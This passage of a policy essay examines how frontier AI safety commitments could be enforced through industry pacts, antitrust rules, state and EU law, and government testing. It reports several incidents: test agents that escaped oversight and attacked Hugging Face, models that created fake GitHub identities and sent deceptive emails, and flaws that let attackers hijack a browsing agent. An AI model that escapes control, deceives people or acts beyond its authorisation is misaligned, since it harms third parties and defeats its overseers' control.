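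*The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency wanted more than this and had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing research because nobody could assume that discoveries would stay within a few labs.

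In both cases the companies cooperated over information, which took little from either of them. Neither gave up any speed.

### How a coordinated pause would work

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that would require developers to give up speed together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

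1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

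The third step distinguishes this from an ordinary pause commitment. A developer loses less by admitting a failure if its rivals have to stop too, so it has less reason to interpret an ambiguous test as a pass.

The scheme is less attractive to the leading developer. Rivals with weaker models have no comparable work to pause, so they can use the leader's pause to catch up. The leader therefore has a reason to test less rigorously or not to sign. Outside testers would help prevent weak testing but would not make the leader more willing to sign.

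False alarms could also destroy the pact. If six developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a danger, the chance of at least one needless pause in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each failure would cut that to about 6 percent. But the possibly dangerous work would continue during the second test unless the developer whose model failed had already stopped.

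#### What would keep members in?

Members of a voluntary pact can do little to punish a cheater except expel it. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, uses a theoretical model to examine when the threat of expulsion is enough. In the model, a broker arranges deals in which labs share computing power and data, and charges a fee that pays for alignment research. If a lab avoids the fee by dealing with a partner directly, the broker shuts it out of future deals. The threat works best in a small group, where labs expect to need each other again and can easily see who has cheated.

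The same calculation shows how much a pause pact would have to offer its members. Suppose cheating on a pause is worth 2 billion dollars to a developer, and a benefit next year is worth 90 percent of the same benefit now. All future years of membership are then worth nine times one year's benefit. If the others are certain to detect cheating, membership must be worth at least 222 million dollars a year to each developer to deter it (2 billion / 9). If the chance of detection is only 50 percent, that rises to 444 million. Shared jailbreak reports are useful, but they are probably worth less than that.

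The pact could offer more valuable benefits, such as shared computing power. Kapelko warns that these would speed up the race unless the fees paid for enough safety research. If that research also made models more capable, the extra cooperation could do more harm than good.

### An industry regulator with a government above it

Compulsory membership keeps members from leaving. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can fine or suspend them, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect and hears appeals against its penalties.

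Mark, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a similar body for AI. Combined with FINRA's powers, the design would work roughly like this:

1. A law requires every frontier developer to join and names a government agency to supervise the body.
2. Each company gets a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency has approved.
3. Technical committees, which include safety staff on loan from the companies, draft rules such as mandatory expert attacks on a model before release.
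4. The agency approves, rejects or changes the rules.
5. The body inspects its members and punishes breaches, and companies can appeal to the agency.

Industry fees would let the body pay market wages, which government agencies usually can't. The number of independent directors matters because, with six companies on the board, independents need seven seats to outvote them all.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American body, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by *The Information* that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.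 It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, which could fill some of the gaps in the White House Accord.

The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled inside the Trump administration, so they went ahead without it. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The new body would also define how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, which could be very valuable if it stopped companies from interpreting those promises in whatever way was most convenient.

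The plan resembles FINRA but lacks the features that give FINRA its power. Membership is voluntary, so a developer could leave to avoid a costly rule. No agency can reject a weak rule, and the companies had not said how the body could penalize a member that broke its rules.

Even self-regulation with compulsory membership and a supervisor can fail. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without uncovering his enormous fraud, and the SEC missed it too. These features make enforcement possible, but it still depends on examiners looking in the right place.

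### The record in other industries

#### Nuclear operators

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant would destroy the whole industry. INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant about every two years. It rates the plants and shares the ratings with the chief executives of all the companies, so those whose plants are badly run face pressure from their peers.

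A bad INPO rating also costs an operator money, because the operators' mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Federal law makes every reactor owner help pay for a major accident at anyone else's plant, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a financial reason to want the others inspected properly.

INPO says that the typical American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none by 2010. Federal regulation also became stricter over that period and operators gained experience, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit.

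The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) a case in which peer pressure failed. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change senior management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. INPO's inspections had identified the problem, but the company acted only after the regulator closed the plant.

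#### Chemical companies

In 1984, a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. At the end of the decade, the American chemical industry's association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. All members had to commit to the codes, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they followed them, and the programme had no explicit penalties.

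Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Using official records of toxic releases from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, they compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The programme had also attracted companies that polluted more than their peers, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation.

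Because companies chose whether to join, the study can't rule out that members would have done even worse without the programme. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this self-selection in a later study (2013) and still found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

The same two researchers found that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents by about two-thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its workers, so the company gains from learning how to prevent one, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Industry codes seem to work much better when members already want the result and mainly need to know how to achieve it.

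#### Does AI meet the conditions?

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect each company | Yes | No | Only in part |
| A bad report costs the company money | Yes, through insurance | No | Not reliably |
| A regulator can close a dangerous operation | Yes | In some cases | No licensing system like the NRC's |
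| One company's disaster hurts the others | Strongly | Somewhat | Probably, if the disaster is large |
| Members compete for customers | Very little in the 1980s | Yes | Intensely |

There are few frontier developers, which helps, and a public backlash after a catastrophe would probably hurt them all. In most other respects they look more like the chemical companies. The condition in the last row may be the hardest to change. In the 1980s, most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so an engineer from one company could inspect another's reactor without taking its business. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI's unreleased models would learn things worth billions of dollars. A body for AI would therefore need inspectors from independent evaluation labs, and would lose some of the peer pressure that INPO has.

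Shared liability would be easier to copy. If five developers each had to pay 2 billion dollars towards the damage from a disaster caused by any of them, each would have a reason to demand proper inspections of the other four. This would work for large but survivable disasters, and only if the law stopped developers from leaving the pool when another member began to look dangerous.

Supervision often arrives late. Brookings cites the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry-led body under a federal regulator, as a model for AI. Its predecessor relied on voluntary standards until a blackout in 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people. Investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards, and in 2005 Congress made such standards enforceable. The electricity industry could recover from the blackout, but a failure that prompts similar supervision of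 AI may be more severe.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

Developers that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust (competition) law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal per se, so the companies can't defend them by showing good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

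Sharing safety findings is fairly low-risk. A report about a jailbreak contains no prices, and customers of both companies get a safer product. The risk rises if the report also reveals when a company plans to launch a model. A joint slowdown is much riskier because companies that agree not to train or release models are agreeing to supply less, which is what cartels do. (If developers agreed on a minimum price to pay for safety research, that would be price fixing, however good the research.)

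Felstead explains how the risk varies between four versions of coordinated pausing.

| Version | What developers agree to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing, though they face public pressure to stop | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to report failed tests to each other and pause | High |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, promising to pause when any developer fails | Substantial, but easier to defend |
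| Legal requirement | Nothing, because the law orders the pause | None |

A private pact might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition and does not allow the defense that competition itself is dangerous, which is very close to the argument for a joint pause.

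In September 2026, soon after Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of rival labs expressed support, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The suit may fail, because the plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, and companies that watch each other and slow down separately do not break Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Even so, defending the suit costs money and discourages further talks.

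#### Guidance, review letters and exemptions

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on what they will tolerate. In 2014 they told companies that sharing technical information about cyberthreats was highly unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, protected some joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. A pact covering nearly all frontier developers would not meet that condition, so new guidance would need a separate exception for safety. Even then, developers could face private lawsuits, and the next administration could reverse the guidance.

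A business review letter is more specific. Developers describe a planned agreement to the Department of Justice, which says whether it intends to sue or declines to say. A favourable reply describes only the department's present intentions, but developers could request a letter without waiting for Congress. Felstead suggests they may fear getting no clear answer, which would leave them more exposed than before.

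Congress could go further by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount, for companies that notify the government of a project. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, under a transparent process with a time limit and outside review.

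Another possible template is a 2015 law that fully exempts sharing information about cyberthreats from antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance that help to prevent or reduce risks from frontier models. This exemption would suit the Frontier Model Forum (2026), which has called for clearer protections for information sharing, but it would be much less certain to protect a pause.

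Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

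Some lawyers think developers exaggerate the antitrust obstacle. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Opinion was still divided in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a joint slowdown needed any special protection.

Both sides have a point, because they are often talking about different kinds of cooperation. Antitrust law is a good explanation for why developers have not agreed to pause. But the Forum's members have exchanged sensitive information without an exemption since 2025, so the law is a poor excuse for failing to share incident reports, adopt common tests or pay for outside inspectors.

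### Do safety pacts protect incumbents?

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but objected to the largest companies choosing them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though it too proposes a structure for safety talks.

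The suspicion that self-regulation would restrict competition is reasonable. If testing and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend 20 percent. A large company might therefore welcome an expensive rule that did little for safety. Regular safety meetings would also give executives a chance to coordinate on prices or launch dates.

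A common reply is to exempt small developers until their models become dangerous enough to matter. This solves most of the cost problem, but somebody still has to choose the threshold. The planned standards body would decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round, which spares them the cost for now. But if they don't help write the standards, they may later have to meet ones that suit Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

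Mark responds to the fear of industry capture by arguing that the alternative has the same problem, because technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying. A supervised body would move some of that influence into a public process where the government and outsiders have a formal role. This is a good argument for supervision, but it gives much less support to a body that the three companies run alone.

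Whether a pact protects incumbents also depends on what it restricts. A pause that binds only the leaders helps their rivals catch up, so it is a poor way to form a cartel. A speed limit on everyone is more suspicious because it can freeze the current ranking, and an expensive entry requirement is more suspicious still. Legislators could therefore be fairly generous with antitrust exemptions for short pauses after a failed test, and much stricter about rules that decide who may compete. In either case, an agency outside the industry should approve what triggers the restriction and when it ends, and the exemption should not cover agreements on prices or on dividing up customers.

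## What do laws and state agencies add?

A developer can leave an industry body, but it has to follow the law wherever it wants to do business. Governments can fine a company that breaks a safety commitment and force it to hand over documents, and some can keep a model off the market. So far they have had three ways to turn promises into legal duties. California and New York passed statutes that require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The European Union imposed broader safety duties and backed a code that explains how developers can meet them. Regulators can also use consumer law to treat a broken promise as deception.

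| Law | Whom it covers | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same companies | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
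| AI Act and Code of Practice, EU | Models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, US | Most companies that sell to consumers | Usually no fine for a first deception, but heavy fines for breaking a later order | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Anthropic and OpenAI under investigation |

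### California and New York

SB 53 made California the first state with a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they handle catastrophic risk. The text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* adds that a large developer must review its framework every year and may not misstate whether it is complying.

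Legislators softened the bill before they passed it. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, among other changes. Some kinds of incident now count as critical only if they cause harm, so a developer may not have to report a near miss. Developers also no longer have to publish their risk assessments of models they use only internally. Instead, they send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

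The penalty is large enough to deter developers from breaking promises that are cheap to keep. If skipping a required test saves a developer $300,000, a $1 million fine deters it as long as the chance of getting caught is above 30 percent. But the penalty is far too small to deter a developer from breaking a promise to pause when the pause would cost $2 billion. Even if the state were certain to detect the breach, it would have to prove 2,000 separate violations at the maximum penalty before breaking the promise became unprofitable. Any further deterrent has to come from the embarrassment of breaking the law and from how customers, investors and other courts react to the violation.

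In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, though it admitted that the text was ambiguous. Its defence therefore relied on ambiguous text that it had written itself and that nobody outside the company had approved.

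The original bill for New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it much closer to SB 53. It still goes further than SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, which lets it close loopholes without waiting for another statute.

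Illinois lawmakers passed a similar measure, SB 315, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### Can a company weaken its framework and then comply?

SB 53 lets a developer change its safety framework. If the change is material, the developer has to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change or judge whether the reasons are good. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

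SB 53 may not have applied to that promise. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Companies have good legal reasons to separate the two, but doing so lets a developer put modest commitments in the document the state enforces and more ambitious ones in a document it can change freely.

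California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This matters most for companies with the weakest voluntary commitments. Several signatories of the Seoul commitments never published a framework, which would now be illegal for a company that meets California's thresholds.

Because SB 53 makes frameworks easy to revise, there is no serious danger that legal force will lock in bad rules, as some people worry it will. A more likely problem is that lawyers will replace "we will" with "we may" so that companies make no clear promise they could break.

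One remedy would be to let a developer strengthen its framework immediately but make it wait 90 days before weakening it, during which the regulator could object. Under this rule, Anthropic's rewrite of 24 February would not have taken effect until 25 May. The company would sometimes have to follow an outdated rule for three months, and the regulator would have to decide whether a revision that strengthened some parts and weakened others was weaker overall. These drawbacks seem small compared with letting a developer delete a promise just before it falls due.

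### The European code

In the EU, developers' safety duties come from the AI Act, so a developer can't remove them by editing its own framework. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Independent experts drew up the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show developers how to meet these requirements.

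A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter works through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a framework that defines levels of risk and explains which levels it will accept, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies the risks of a particular model, tests for them and applies safeguards, leaving a margin for error.
3. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, it must take further measures, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model.
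4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model that sets out the evidence, usually before release.
5. It keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents, within two days for the most urgent kind.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show that it complies in some other way.

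A signatory can revise its framework too, but it has to explain the change to the AI Office. If the Commission thinks the revised framework no longer satisfies the Act, it can demand information, test the model, require new safeguards and ultimately order the model off the European market. Of the institutions considered so far, the Commission comes closest to being an outsider with the power to reject a revision.

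The fines are also much larger. A company with a worldwide turnover of $67 billion could be fined up to about $2 billion. That would be enough to cancel the gain from skipping the pause in the example if the Commission were certain to detect it. If the chance of detection were 50 percent, the company's turnover would have to be about $133 billion for the maximum fine to have the same effect.

It is still uncertain how much the Commission will use these powers. It gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026. Developers also propose their own levels of acceptable risk, so enforcement depends on officials who are confident enough to reject a company's technical judgment. The Act applies mainly to models that companies supply in Europe, so a developer that uses a powerful model only for its own research in San Francisco may largely escape it.

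### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission can act without an AI statute because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A safety claim counts as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had begun investigating both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic had warned the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs models.

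The FTC's cases against Facebook show how a voluntary promise can become an order with serious penalties attached. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. It paid no fine, but for 20 years it had to avoid misrepresenting its privacy practices and submit to independent assessments every two years. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. But the two settlements were seven years apart, and an AI developer might release dozens of models in that time.

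California has gone further than the FTC by suing OpenAI. The state served the company with a subpoena in late September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and filed the suit in November over an attack that July. Hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models had got onto the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

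The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet tested these allegations.

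The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. Unfair competition law covers deceptive practices, so it suits a claim about false assurances. The nuisance claim is that the company's testing endangers the public. It doesn't depend on a promise, so a developer can't avoid it by promising less. Older, broader laws may be more useful than SB 53 for serious incidents that come nowhere near killing 50 people.

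The state can also issue a subpoena, which METR and Apollo Research cannot do, and a company that refuses to answer risks a court order. A subpoena doesn't guarantee quick answers, though. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accused OpenAI of handing over little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Consumer law is good at punishing companies that break their promises, but a company can avoid this by promising less. A company that openly drops its promise to pause isn't deceiving customers who sign up afterwards. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is easier for a claim about privacy than for a promise to delay a model that nobody has bought yet. A careful company that makes detailed commitments also gives investigators more to check than one that promises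 nothing. Enforcement could therefore discourage companies from making commitments unless a law such as SB 53 requires them all to publish a framework.

### State evaluators

Regulators need to know what a model can do before they can judge whether a developer has handled it responsibly. The United Kingdom set up the first AI safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Congress provided much less for CAISI's predecessor, up to $10 million in 2024.

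Both depend on developers' cooperation, because they have no legal power to make a company hand over a model or to stop its release. But they can offer expertise that private testers lack, including knowledge of classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks. They also don't need developers' fees.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had strong reasons to fix such flaws, so this cooperation is evidence that state testers can find problems, but weaker evidence that they can make a developer do something expensive.

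The British institute can get deep access to AI models. In July 2026 it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI with internet access on and important cyber safeguards off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The tests revealed behaviour that a more cautious set-up would probably have missed, but they also showed that a state evaluator can cause the kind of incident it exists to prevent. Afterwards, the institute began building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

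### Executive Order 14409 and the private rulebook

In early June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told officials to create a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models. Two months later, the White House presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, which agreed to it. Nolan describes how it reportedly works. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the finished product. Officials from several agencies review the model in a high-security environment, and the developer's staff have limited access to it during that time.

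The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. The administration decided not to publish the framework.

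The government has reason to keep some details of its model reviews secret. Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, and a detailed list of what officials look for could help an adversary. But these risks don't justify hiding which companies take part, what kinds of model they submit or whether a review took place. The government could publish this information and keep the tests classified. A conditional commitment works only if each developer can see what the others are doing, and without this information a developer can't tell whether its rivals submitted anything.

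Critics from different camps objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for enforceable AI rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of "a behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Five Democratic senators asked for answers about the standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

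The review also comes late. If a company uses a new AI model internally for six months before releasing it, officials who receive it 30 days before launch see it five months after the company does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay that long can make joint pacing unravel. The temporary limits on staff access are a small improvement because they restrict internal use as well as release.

Although the review is voluntary, the government can intervene in other ways. In June 2026, officials imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted partners. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls, a legal technology firm sued, and the Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of the month but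 reserved the right to reconsider.

So the executive branch could restrict a frontier model without a new statute, at least for a few weeks. But unpredictable power does little to support safety commitments. A developer has more reason to build expensive safeguards if it knows they will get its model approved than if officials might block the model anyway.

### A mandatory test that can't stop a release

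OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in early June, proposes compulsory testing. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before their public release and recommend safeguards. It could not approve or block a release, and if it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to disclose the findings and explain how they responded. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation.

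Later that month, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) argues that the test would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Suppose CAISI can run two evaluations at a time, each takes 30 days, and the deadline is also 30 days. If five developers submit models in the same week, three can release theirs without a completed evaluation. Developers often release models within days of a rival's launch, so such a queue seems quite likely.

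The test would also depend on measurements that don't yet exist. OpenAI wants CAISI to track loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure either, and that CAISI would develop the methods partly with the companies it was measuring. The plan doesn't define "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability rely on the term.

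OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan's main worry is that the state laws could end before the federal evaluations are ready, leaving developers with neither SB 53 nor a working replacement to obey. Congress could abolish the state laws in a day, but building the evaluations might take years. One safeguard would be to keep each state rule in force until the federal agency had completed a set number of evaluations under the new system.

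Testing could still be useful without the power to block a release. If CAISI warned a developer in writing that a model could help somebody build a weapon, and the developer released it unchanged, the warning would be powerful evidence in a later lawsuit. It would raise both the developer's chance of exposure and the resulting loss. But this works only if courts can hold developers liable for severe harm, and Khan notes that OpenAI's plan states that principle without turning it into a workable rule.

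Anthropic proposed a stronger version eight days after OpenAI. According to Khan, it would resemble aviation regulation, in that the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. The government could therefore stop a release that a company's own framework allowed. Testing errors would also do more harm, since an inaccurate test could keep a safe and valuable model off the market.

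### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several versions of mandatory review in 2026. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises one that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced in July. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill from the same month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September. Warner also offered a simpler bill that month.

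| Proposal | Government access before release | Power over a developer or model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | Mandatory CAISI evaluation | Recommendations only |
| Warner's July bill | NSA receives the model's weights 21 days before | Fines of at least $100,000 a day while the model is available |
| House "kill switch" bill | Not its main purpose | Government can shut down or restrict risky models |
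| Senate negotiators' draft | Government decides whether a model is safe enough | Government can block unsafe models; developers owe a duty of care |
| Warner's September bill | Safety board gets access 45 days before | Board sets enforceable technical standards |

The fine in Warner's July bill would total $36.5 million a year at its minimum rate. That might persuade a company to hand over a model if doing so cost little, but not if it cost $2 billion.

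On September 29, the day Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, Warner sought unanimous consent in the Senate for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Unanimous consent skips the usual vote but fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner's office confirmed this to a local newspaper.

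Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the debate over a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers would have had 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it put national security in imminent danger. Warner told the Senate that he had pared the bill down as far as possible. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor from Hawaii, asked whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would really regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

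Cruz replied that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. One objection defeats a request for unanimous consent, so the episode doesn't show how most senators would have voted. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, had called for mandatory testing that day.

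Cruz was working on his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on the bill had stalled too by the end of September.

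Whether federal law should override state AI laws was a recurring obstacle. The September draft would have overridden them, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from two House members that would do so for three years. ARI (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to let states set stricter rules than any federal minimum. A national rule would spare developers from meeting different requirements in different states, but replacing SB 53 with a weaker federal law could make safety commitments less durable than they are now.

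### Capture, delay and small developers

An agency that regulates a few technically sophisticated companies may come to share their views. Khan warns that a body which keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party involved. OpenAI's plan suggests that AI researchers serve temporary tours in government, which would bring in scarce expertise but also people who may hope to return to a developer.

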